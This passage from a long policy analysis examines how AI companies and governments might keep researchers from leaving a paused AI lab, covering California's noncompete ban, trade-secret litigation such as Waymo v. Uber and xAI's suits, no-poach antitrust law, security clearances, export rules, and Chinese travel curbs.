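Under the main exception, someone who sells all their shares in a company along with its goodwill can agree not to compete with the buyer. A lab couldn't use this exception to bind staff just because they own stock, since California courts have refused to enforce noncompetes when an employer sold an employee a few shares as a pretext. But an established AI company that bought a spin-out lab outright could bind the founders. The hiring-and-licensing deals that big AI companies often prefer might not qualify, because the founders might not sell their shares.

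Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the ban. One wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600 and required employers to tell staff that their noncompetes were void. The other extended the ban to contracts signed outside California and let employees sue companies that tried to enforce noncompetes, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the notice requirement, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

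The notices matter because people obey contracts that no court would enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 American workers in 2014 and found that noncompetes were about as common in states that don't enforce them as in states that do. Workers who had signed one often turned down competitors' offers because of it, even where it had no legal force.

Courts elsewhere may not follow California's rule that noncompetes signed in other states are void. If a researcher signs a noncompete in Florida and then takes a job in San Francisco, a Florida judge may enforce it while a California judge declares it void, and the result could depend on who reaches court first.

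### What a California lab may still use

Every frontier lab can make its staff promise to keep its secrets. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer lists breach of such an agreement as its first claim. But the promise can't be too broad. In 2020 a California appeals court voided confidentiality terms that covered so much ordinary knowledge of securities trading that the employee could not have worked in the field again. A lab can forbid a former employee to reveal the settings of its last training run, but a ban on using anything they know about training models would be too broad.

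Vesting is legal too. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an employee who resigns can lose unvested stock, because they haven't yet earned it. But in 1965 it had refused to let a company cancel a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. A California lab can therefore take unvested stock from researchers who resign, but it can't make those who join a rival give up more, such as their vested stock, than those who leave for other work.

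Bonuses have been harder to use to retain staff since January 2026, when section 16608 of the code began voiding most contracts that make employees repay money when they leave. Employers can still recover part of some sign-on bonuses if the employee leaves within two years. A lab that wanted to keep researchers through a pause would be safer paying each instalment after the researcher had stayed, since it couldn't count on recovering money paid in advance.

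Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee is still paid but may not work for anyone else. In California, it works only while the employee agrees to it. A researcher who accepts three months' paid notice owes the company loyalty until the job ends, but most Californian employees can resign at any time. If a contract stopped them from starting a new job after they resigned, a court would probably treat it as a noncompete, even if the company kept paying them.

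A stronger alternative is the fixed-term employment contract used in Hollywood, which California allows for up to seven years. A judge can't order an actor to perform, but can sometimes bar one with unusual talents from performing for anyone else until the term ends. In 2019 a California judge also ordered Netflix to stop luring away Fox executives who were under fixed-term contracts. A lab could offer its leading researchers similar contracts, but it would have to do so before it paused, and researchers with offers from other labs would want a lot in return. Courts also might not treat machine-learning researchers the way they treat film stars.

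### What a trade-secret suit must prove

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and the methods used to train them easily qualify, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means. Stealing a trade secret can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count.

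The hardest case is a departing employee who copies nothing but remembers a lot. In such cases, some courts outside California have applied a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which holds that an employee whose new job is sufficiently similar can't help using what they know.

The best-known example is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager, knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for its sports drinks. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. He took a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade, and a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. The court compared PepsiCo to a team whose player had joined the opposition with the playbook before a big game. Redmond's lack of candour about his plans also influenced the judges.

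A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), after Douglas Whyte left Schlage for a rival lock maker that also sold to Home Depot. The court reasoned that an order based on the doctrine stops someone from working, rather than just from using particular secrets. It would give the employer a noncompete that the employee had never agreed to and that would have been void even if they had. Employers can't avoid this problem by suing under federal law, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids judges to restrict a new job merely because of what a person knows.

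This difference could determine whether a paused company can keep its methods secret. A researcher who left knowing how to build a frontier model would be in much the same position as Redmond. An Illinois judge might bar them from similar work for a few months, while a California judge would require evidence that they had taken or used trade secrets.

### What Waymo's suit against Uber achieved

Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files shortly before he resigned from Google's self-driving car project in January 2016. He then founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that August. Google's car project, which had become Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017. In May the judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors the files described. Uber fired him later that month.

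Uber settled with Waymo during the trial in February 2018, giving it shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. Google separately won $179 million from him in an arbitration partly about how he had recruited its staff.

Waymo v. Uber shows that a trade-secret suit can end the career of a spin-out's founder and cost its buyer a lot of money. But Waymo had an unusually strong case, with a record of thousands of downloads, and the court's order still came 16 months after Levandowski left, by which time a one-year pause would have ended.

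### xAI's cases

Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model, accepted an offer from OpenAI in July 2025. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system the same day he gained access to about $7 million from selling his shares, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). xAI also says he later admitted this in writing. The FBI searched Li's home the day before xAI sued him, and he has refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

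In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Because xAI had evidence of copying, it obtained something close to a short noncompete, even though noncompetes are void in California. The case against Li was separate from the one against OpenAI, and in June 2026 he was still denying wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

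xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It complained that eight of its people had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. The complaint contained no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged theft, or that the employees had used stolen secrets once they worked there, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI's success against Li had also weakened this case, because someone who never started at OpenAI couldn't have used anything there.

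xAI then argued that Li had revealed its training techniques to OpenAI engineers in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another attempt. Even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI had only listened, and she held that receiving a secret passively isn't misappropriation. Asking a candidate about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reported.

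If the ruling survives the appeal, labs outside a pause will have a lot of freedom to recruit. They can interview everyone on a paused project and ask each person what they worked on. A candidate who reveals secrets takes a legal risk, but the lab's risk is much smaller if it hasn't asked for them and doesn't use them.

A better complaint might also have failed, because it is hard to show that a stolen method influenced a particular model. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the litigator Sarah Tishler points out that even a model's developers can't fully explain how it works. She suggests looking for progress that is too fast to be independent. In 2019 a judge halted a driverless-car start-up's use of a rival's technology, partly because the start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a key employee left the rival. An expert said nobody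 could have built the system that quickly.

A pause might make this kind of evidence easier to find. If the leaders have stopped and a lab founded by their former staff matches them within three months, a judge would have good reason to be suspicious. A lab that took a year would raise much less suspicion and could say it had copied the leaders' public models.

### Apple's stronger case

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it shows the kind of conduct a former employer needs to allege. Apple alleges that an engineer kept his work laptop and used it to download files from Apple's network after joining OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. OpenAI denies the allegations.

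In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides and other hiring records but refused Apple quick access to OpenAI's research, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). At a hearing he said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for inspection, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

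Apple got much of what it wanted in an agreement about three months after suing. But Apple said in its filing that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, and the agreement doesn't require them to return. A pausing lab could hope for the same result, which would protect its files but not stop its former researchers from working for someone else.

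### Why companies can't agree not to hire

If a lab can't bind its own staff, it might ask other labs not to recruit them. In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar made a series of agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in an email that Steve Jobs had threatened war if Google hired from a particular Apple team.

The US Department of Justice sued the six companies in September 2010, alleging that the agreements restrained competition for workers. The companies settled at once, promising to stop but paying no fines. About 64,000 employees then brought their own case against the six companies and Lucasfilm. Three of the seven paid a total of $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected the other four's first offer of $324.5 million as too low and approved $415 million in 2015. Together the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee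 before legal fees. Penalties could be higher now, because the department announced in 2016 that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes.

A federal appeals court held in a 2015 case that California's Section 16600 isn't limited to contracts between employers and employees, according to Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California*. A hiring agreement between two labs could therefore be void as well as illegal.

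Antitrust law permits some hiring limits that are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Companies in a pause could argue that the pause is such a project and would collapse without a no-hire term. But a court might question the pause itself, since it is an agreement among competitors to produce less.

Paused companies would also gain little from agreeing not to hire each other's staff, because moves between paused labs don't weaken a pause. Hiring by labs outside the pause does weaken it, but those labs have no reason to promise not to hire. An outside lab can legally decide on its own, without an agreement with anyone, not to recruit a paused company's staff, but it would give up the best recruiting opportunity it is ever likely to have.

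### Whether the ban makes people move

Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that section 16600 helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, while engineers in California could change jobs freely, and their knowledge spread to new companies. Gilson noted that California took its ban from a model code drafted for New York, long before California had a technology industry. The ban was therefore not a response to engineers already changing jobs.

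Engineers in Silicon Valley might have changed jobs often even if California had enforced noncompetes, because the region also had Stanford, military contracts, venture capital and many employers within driving distance of one another.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested Gilson's idea in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They used a monthly government survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry from 1994 to 2001. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employers in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the sample's average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved more often than those in other states, which fits a statewide law better than the culture of one valley. But Californians in other industries didn't move unusually often, although the ban covered them too. At most, then, the ban increases mobility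 where employers already want to hire one another's staff.

A sudden change in the law gives better evidence of how noncompetes affect job moves than a comparison of places. Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905 and repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan's inventors, before and after the repeal, with inventors in other states that didn't enforce noncompetes. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others, and the drop was larger among people with narrow technical specialities. Patent records show an inventor's employer only when the inventor files a patent, so the study must have missed some moves. Michigan's troubled car industry could also have affected the result,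 despite the attempt to control for it.

Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction from Michigan in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers only. Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that these workers' mobility rose by 11% and new hires' pay rose by 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is tiny, but the result is roughly the reverse of Michigan's.

These studies suggest that a ban increases mobility somewhat, but by much less than the difference in mobility between Silicon Valley and other places. If California's ban had the same effect as Hawaii's, repealing it would cut departures at OpenAI from an estimated 21 or so per 100 technical staff to about 19. The effect on frontier researchers could be much larger, because the studies average over many people who lacked a noncompete or a rival offer, whereas every researcher in a pausing lab might have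 both. Even so, the studies give no reason to think that California's researchers would stop leaving if the law changed.

Noncompetes also affect which new companies appear. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) used data on 5.5 million new American firms and found that fewer people left to found a company in the same industry where states enforced noncompetes more strictly. The spin-outs that did appear started larger, had better-paid founders and were more likely to survive their first years than other new firms, probably because only founders with strong prospects think it worth risking a lawsuit. Other differences between the states could also explain these results. They still matter here because a small number of strong spin-outs is the greatest threat to a pause.

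### Where noncompetes remain enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission voted in April 2024 to ban nearly all noncompetes in the United States. A judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and in September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal. Noncompetes therefore remain a matter of state law, and the terms researchers face vary widely by state.

| | Longest wait | Pay during the wait | What happens in court |
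|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Only if the employee agrees to stay employed | The noncompete is void |
| Britain, on Google DeepMind's reported terms | About 12 months | Reported as paid for at least some staff | The employer must show that the restriction is reasonable |
| Florida, for high earners | 4 years | Base salary on garden leave; no pay required under a noncompete | The judge must block the new job at first unless the employee has strong evidence against it |

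Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used noncompetes of about six months for some staff in London and up to a year for senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape. Google said it used the noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Google has no such legal power over its staff in California. Even with noncompetes in London, DeepMind has lost many researchers, including David Silver, though without them it might have lost more, or lost them sooner.

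British courts will enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than necessary to protect an interest such as trade secrets or customer relationships. That could make noncompetes hard to enforce during a pause. A judge might agree that DeepMind needed to protect its methods for six months, but keeping someone out of dangerous research elsewhere isn't an ordinary business interest. In November 2025 the British government published options for reform, including a time limit on noncompetes and a complete ban.

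Florida, by contrast, made noncompetes easier to enforce in July 2025. Its new law applies to people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, which would cover almost any AI researcher. An employer can use garden leave, a noncompete or both for up to four years in total, which is longer than any pause an AI company has yet announced. But a Californian lab couldn't write Florida law into its existing contracts, because California's 2024 statutes were meant to stop that. It would have to move its researchers to Florida, and those most likely to quit would have the most reason to refuse.

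### Whether a noncompete would hold a pause

If California allowed one-year noncompetes and every researcher had signed one, a six-month pause would be fairly safe from departures. Someone who resigned on the first day of the pause would still be barred from joining a competitor when it ended. In a two-year pause, the same person could spend the second year at an outside lab. People who had left before the pause could join one even sooner.

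A noncompete could delay a new lab by less than its full term. Thinking Machines took 17 months from its announcement to its first full language model, and new labs spend part of such a period raising money, hiring and finding chips. If investors and colleagues not bound by noncompetes did this work while a founder waited, a one-year noncompete might delay the first model by only a few months. It would be more effective against a move to a rich rival, where a researcher could otherwise be useful within weeks.

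Researchers could also move somewhere that doesn't enforce the contract. In a later study, Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's change in the law led inventors to leave for states that didn't enforce noncompetes, especially the most collaborative inventors and those whose work had the most impact. If every state enforced them, some AI researchers might go abroad instead.

Waiting would cost the companies little. If 100 researchers resigned and each received a salary of $500,000 for a year, the companies would pay $50 million, a thousandth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The researchers would lose much more, including their unvested stock and a year of stock from the new employer, and they might fall behind in their field. Even people who never left could earn less, as the Hawaii study suggests, because their employer would have less reason to match outside offers.

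Noncompetes would also bind people who leave because they think their employer is reckless. Under a one-year noncompete, Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, might have had to wait until the end of 2021 to start work. A researcher's threat to resign over a dangerous training run would be weaker if managers knew that no other lab could hire the researcher for a year. The contract would apply equally to someone who resigns because the company has become too careful, and it would apply every year, even if the company never paused.

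A better contract would take effect only during a pause, cover only the work the company had stopped, and require the company to keep paying the researcher in full. Researchers would remain free to do safety research anywhere or to join another company taking part in the pause. Courts in Britain and most American states would probably be more willing to enforce this contract than an ordinary noncompete, but it would still be void in California under Edwards.

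## How far states can hold researchers through clearances and travel bans

A government could hold researchers to a pause in ways that no company can. It can classify knowledge, imprison people who reveal it, and stop researchers from leaving the country. It can also order every AI lab in the country to stop the same work at once. If the United States did that, researchers who left a paused lab could not legally continue the work at a domestic rival or found a spin-out lab to do it. A national ban would limit the effect of domestic departures on a pause better than any noncompete, without requiring anyone to stay in their job.

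The ban would apply only within the country, so researchers could still work for foreign labs or explain to those labs' staff how the leading models work. Governments have several tools against this, but they designed most of them to protect secrets, not to stop people from leaving.

### What a security clearance controls

A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information. In the United States, investigators look into an applicant's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. Even a cleared person needs a work-related reason to see a particular document.

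A security clearance doesn't stop an engineer from leaving one defence company for another, and it may make the move easier, because government agencies usually accept each other's clearances. Cleared staff have to report foreign travel, but once they give up their access they can generally live where they like.

Everyone who receives classified access signs a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and revealing classified defence information can bring up to ten years in prison. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government hadn't argued that it revealed any secrets.

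A cleared researcher could leave a paused lab for an outside one but couldn't legally tell it anything classified. The threat of prison deters more strongly than a trade-secret suit, but prosecutors would find it just as hard to prove that a new hire had used secrets.

Requiring clearances could even cause departures. The United States normally grants them only to citizens, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. Some of those people are citizens, so the share who couldn't get a clearance must be lower, but the labs don't publish their own figures. If only cleared staff could do frontier research, many non-citizens would have to leave their projects, and a foreign lab would be an obvious place to continue them.

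### Proposals to vet AI staff

The US government has so far offered labs help with vetting instead of requiring clearances. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, and lists personnel vetting as one form of help they may offer. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

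A proposal in Just Security would make checks stricter as an employee's access increases. Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation. California law is an obstacle because it lets applicants request certain reports by outside investigators, and companies don't want to give a suspected spy a counterintelligence file. Federal agencies could avoid this problem by keeping the file and giving the company only a recommendation.

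Two US bills would tighten security, but neither would stop staff at frontier labs from resigning or require them to hold clearances. S. 5601, which two senators introduced in September 2026, would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The GATE Act would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories unless officials cleared them, according to Rep. Pat Harrigan's office (2026), but it doesn't apply to AI companies.

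The labs already copy parts of the clearance system. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and that OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company's most advanced AI team works. These measures limit how much any one person can learn and take with them when they leave, but can also slow research by keeping colleagues apart.

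### Whether a government could classify AI research

Under the executive order that governs most classified information, US officials can classify only what the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce, so they normally can't classify a training method that OpenAI develops with its own money. A 1951 law lets officials impose secrecy on private inventions, but it works through patent applications, and a lab can use a method without patenting it.

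Nuclear technology is the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for life.

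A similar law for AI would close a gap in trade-secret law, which lets a rival use whatever it discovers independently. If Congress made a dangerous training method born secret, a spin-out lab that rediscovered the method couldn't legally explain it to uncleared staff or to a foreign partner. The law would apply even if the lab had hired no one from a paused company.

Such a law would be much harder to write than the nuclear one. When Congress created Restricted Data in 1946, the government controlled nearly all of the country's nuclear research. AI research takes place at many companies and universities, it goes into everyday products, and researchers have already published much of it. A broad definition could make ordinary software research a crime, while a narrow one could miss the next important method.

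The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the government can keep privately developed ideas secret in this way without violating free speech. In 1979 The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an explanation of the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An AI method that hundreds of researchers at several companies already knew would be even harder to keep secret.

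### Rules on whom researchers may help

Export law already limits whom researchers may share some technology with. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Employers need a separate licence for each employee who requires one, and must keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. Exceptions cover citizens of some partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens.

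On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its foreign staff's access to them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiations.

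Officials can cut off foreign researchers' access to a lab's best models overnight, without a new law. This could stop their work during a pause, but it would also give them a reason to leave, and they would still remember what they had learned. The export rule also doesn't apply when one American tells another about a training method, even if the listener works for an outside lab.

A US export rule from October 2022 restricts what people do as well as what they share. It requires "US persons" to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. Within days, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Violating export law can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

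The US government could write a rule like the chip rule that barred US persons from doing paused work for any foreign lab that hadn't joined the pause. It would cover remote work and wouldn't require anyone to give up their passport. Of the existing American tools, this one comes closest to what a pause would need. But the Commerce Department justified the chip rule by citing military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and it might need a similar argument for AI research.

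The people most likely to go abroad could also escape such a rule most easily. A researcher on a work visa is a US person only while in the country, so the rule would stop applying when they left. Americans can give up their citizenship, as Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, reportedly did after 2022. Wealthy people who do this may owe tax as if they had sold all their assets, which would be expensive for someone with tens of millions of dollars in AI stock.

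In 2022 Congress also imposed a kind of noncompete on former intelligence staff who held certain jobs, barring them from working for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months. The year before, three former US intelligence and military operatives had agreed to pay about $1.7 million for having helped the United Arab Emirates hack computers. A similar federal law for AI researchers would override California's ban on noncompetes. To be useful in a pause, it would also have to cover private employers, since governments don't control most outside labs.

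### Passports and visas

The United States has no general system of exit permits, but citizens normally need a valid passport to leave legally. In the 1950s the State Department refused one to the painter Rockwell Kent, who wouldn't say under oath whether he had been a communist. In Kent v. Dulles (1958), the Supreme Court held that freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. It ruled five to four that Congress hadn't authorised officials to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

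Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, lost a similar case. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979 because he was travelling abroad to expose undercover CIA officers. In Haig v. Agee (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation because his activities threatened serious damage to national security.

A researcher who wanted to work for a foreign lab would fall somewhere between these two men. A court might uphold revoking the passport of someone who planned to take dangerous secrets to a hostile government, but probably not the passports of everyone who had ever worked at a paused company. Revoking American passports also would not stop researchers who hold foreign ones.

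The government can also use visas to control researchers who hold them, but visas are better for removing people than for keeping them. H-1B holders who lose their jobs face a 60-day limit on staying in the country. This does little to stop them from joining a rich rival, because they can switch jobs once another employer files the paperwork. If a paused lab dismissed them, the limit could force them out of the country just when the government wanted them to stay.

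Officials could instead offer permanent residence to foreign researchers who kept to permitted work, though this would also make it easier for them to change jobs. There is little sign of such a plan. According to Lawfare, when asked how the administration would recruit the world's best AI researchers, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, mostly talked about electricians and other skilled trades.

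China would welcome some of these people. It recruits through a programme called Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no previous ties to the country, according to Just Security.

### China's travel restrictions

China has gone much further than the United States in restricting AI researchers' travel. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI leaders not to visit the United States because it feared leaks, theft of technology and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had told some staff they could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company, High-Flyer, was holding their passports.

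In 2026 the restrictions spread across the industry, and top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Chinese universities and state companies have had similar rules for years, but officials now also select people at private firms for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By September, officials were telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Researchers whose relatives stay behind have a strong reason to return.

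Both accounts come from Bloomberg and rely on anonymous sources, and neither gives the number of people affected. An approval rule is less strict than a ban, and nobody outside the government knows how often officials refuse.

Chinese authorities have also barred particular people from leaving the country. Manus, an AI start-up, began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. While the Chinese government investigated the deal, it barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. The government could stop them even though the company had moved abroad, because they were in China when the order came. It later told Meta to undo the purchase.

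China's new border rules took effect on 15 September. If a citizen commits a crime abroad that endangers national security, officials can bar them from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Officials can also bar people from leaving if they threaten industrial or technological security by breaking technology-export rules, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity and won't affect ordinary travellers. The rules give officials a clearer legal basis for treating a researcher who takes know-how abroad as a security threat.

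These powers could help enforce a pause if China joined one, since its researchers couldn't easily leave for a country that hadn't. But Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Students who expect to need permission to travel once they are established have a reason to leave before then. The measures may therefore keep today's leading researchers in China but prompt some of the next generation to leave.

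### How earlier attempts worked

In 1718 Britain made it a crime to recruit its skilled workers for foreign countries. A craftsman who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Later laws increased the penalties for recruiters and banned the export of textile machines.

Samuel Slater got round these laws by memorising what he knew. He had served his apprenticeship at a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1789 he sailed to New York without any drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had money, workers and machines that didn't work properly. Slater rebuilt the machines with local craftsmen, and Brown's mill was spinning cotton by water power about 15 months after Slater left England. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824.

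Eighteenth-century officials had no passport database, so a modern state could much more easily stop a man like Slater at the port. He is still a useful precedent, because Brown had nearly everything he needed except someone who understood the machines. A foreign lab with plenty of chips but a mediocre research team is in a similar position.

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country, and the authorities could refuse one on the grounds that the applicant had worked with secrets, whether or not this was true. Alexander Lerner, a leading expert on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), applied to emigrate in 1971. He lost his job and didn't get out until 1988.

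The Soviet system kept most of its secret scientists in the country, but only by controlling everyone's movements. It also wasted talent, since people who asked to leave often lost their research jobs. That waste would matter less in a pause, where the aim is for people to stop working. In 1974 the US Congress penalized such restrictions through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration.

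Travel bans do little to stop people from passing on secrets without leaving the country. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied at Los Alamos, had become a British citizen in 1942, and the British security service had vetted him several times. He gave the Soviet Union bomb designs through couriers while still doing his job, and he confessed only in 1950. A failure like this is likely when many people hold clearances. If each of 1,000 cleared researchers had a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%.

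From 1972, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He got access to secret designs for the centrifuges used in enrichment, partly because his employer asked him to translate documents. Dutch officials became suspicious, and in 1975 the company moved him to less sensitive work, but that December he went to Pakistan and didn't return. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and was soon running Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't received a proper summons.

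Khan's employer limited his access only after he had learned a great deal, and once he was back in Pakistan, the Dutch couldn't reach him. An AI pause could face the same problem, because by the time officials decide that a kind of research is too dangerous, many of the people who know how to do it may already have left.

Governments have also tried paying scientists to stay. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western officials feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow, which began giving the scientists grants for civilian research in 1994. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

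Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to do so. The survey measured only what scientists said they would consider, and those who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, there was no large exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to such countries.

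The money didn't always reach the right people. In 2007 US government auditors examined a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists it had paid on the projects they reviewed hadn't claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. An AI programme would need to choose recipients more carefully and pay them far more, because Soviet scientists were poor, while AI researchers can get offers worth millions. But there are fewer AI researchers, and paying 1,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, about 2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A government could afford that, though the people with the best outside offers would probably want more.

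### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or protecting other people's rights.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, narrowly interprets the treaty's exceptions to the right to leave a country. In 1999 it wrote that restrictions must be proportionate and use the least intrusive means that would work, and that a state can't stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

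Bartik v. Russia (2006) concerned a man who had worked on rockets at a state design bureau and signed a secrecy agreement. After he left the job, Russia refused for years to give him a passport for foreign travel, although he wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia and pointed out that he could have passed on secrets without leaving the country.

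That reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because a researcher can describe a training method in a video call and do much of the work from anywhere with an internet connection. An exit ban would mainly prevent a researcher from working in person each day with a new team abroad. A government that wanted to prevent more would also have to monitor the researcher's communications.

A blanket ban on foreign travel by AI researchers would therefore be very hard to defend under the treaty. A short ban, with a right of appeal, on someone who knew how to build an exceptionally dangerous system would be easier to defend, especially if officials had evidence that the person planned to pass on that knowledge.

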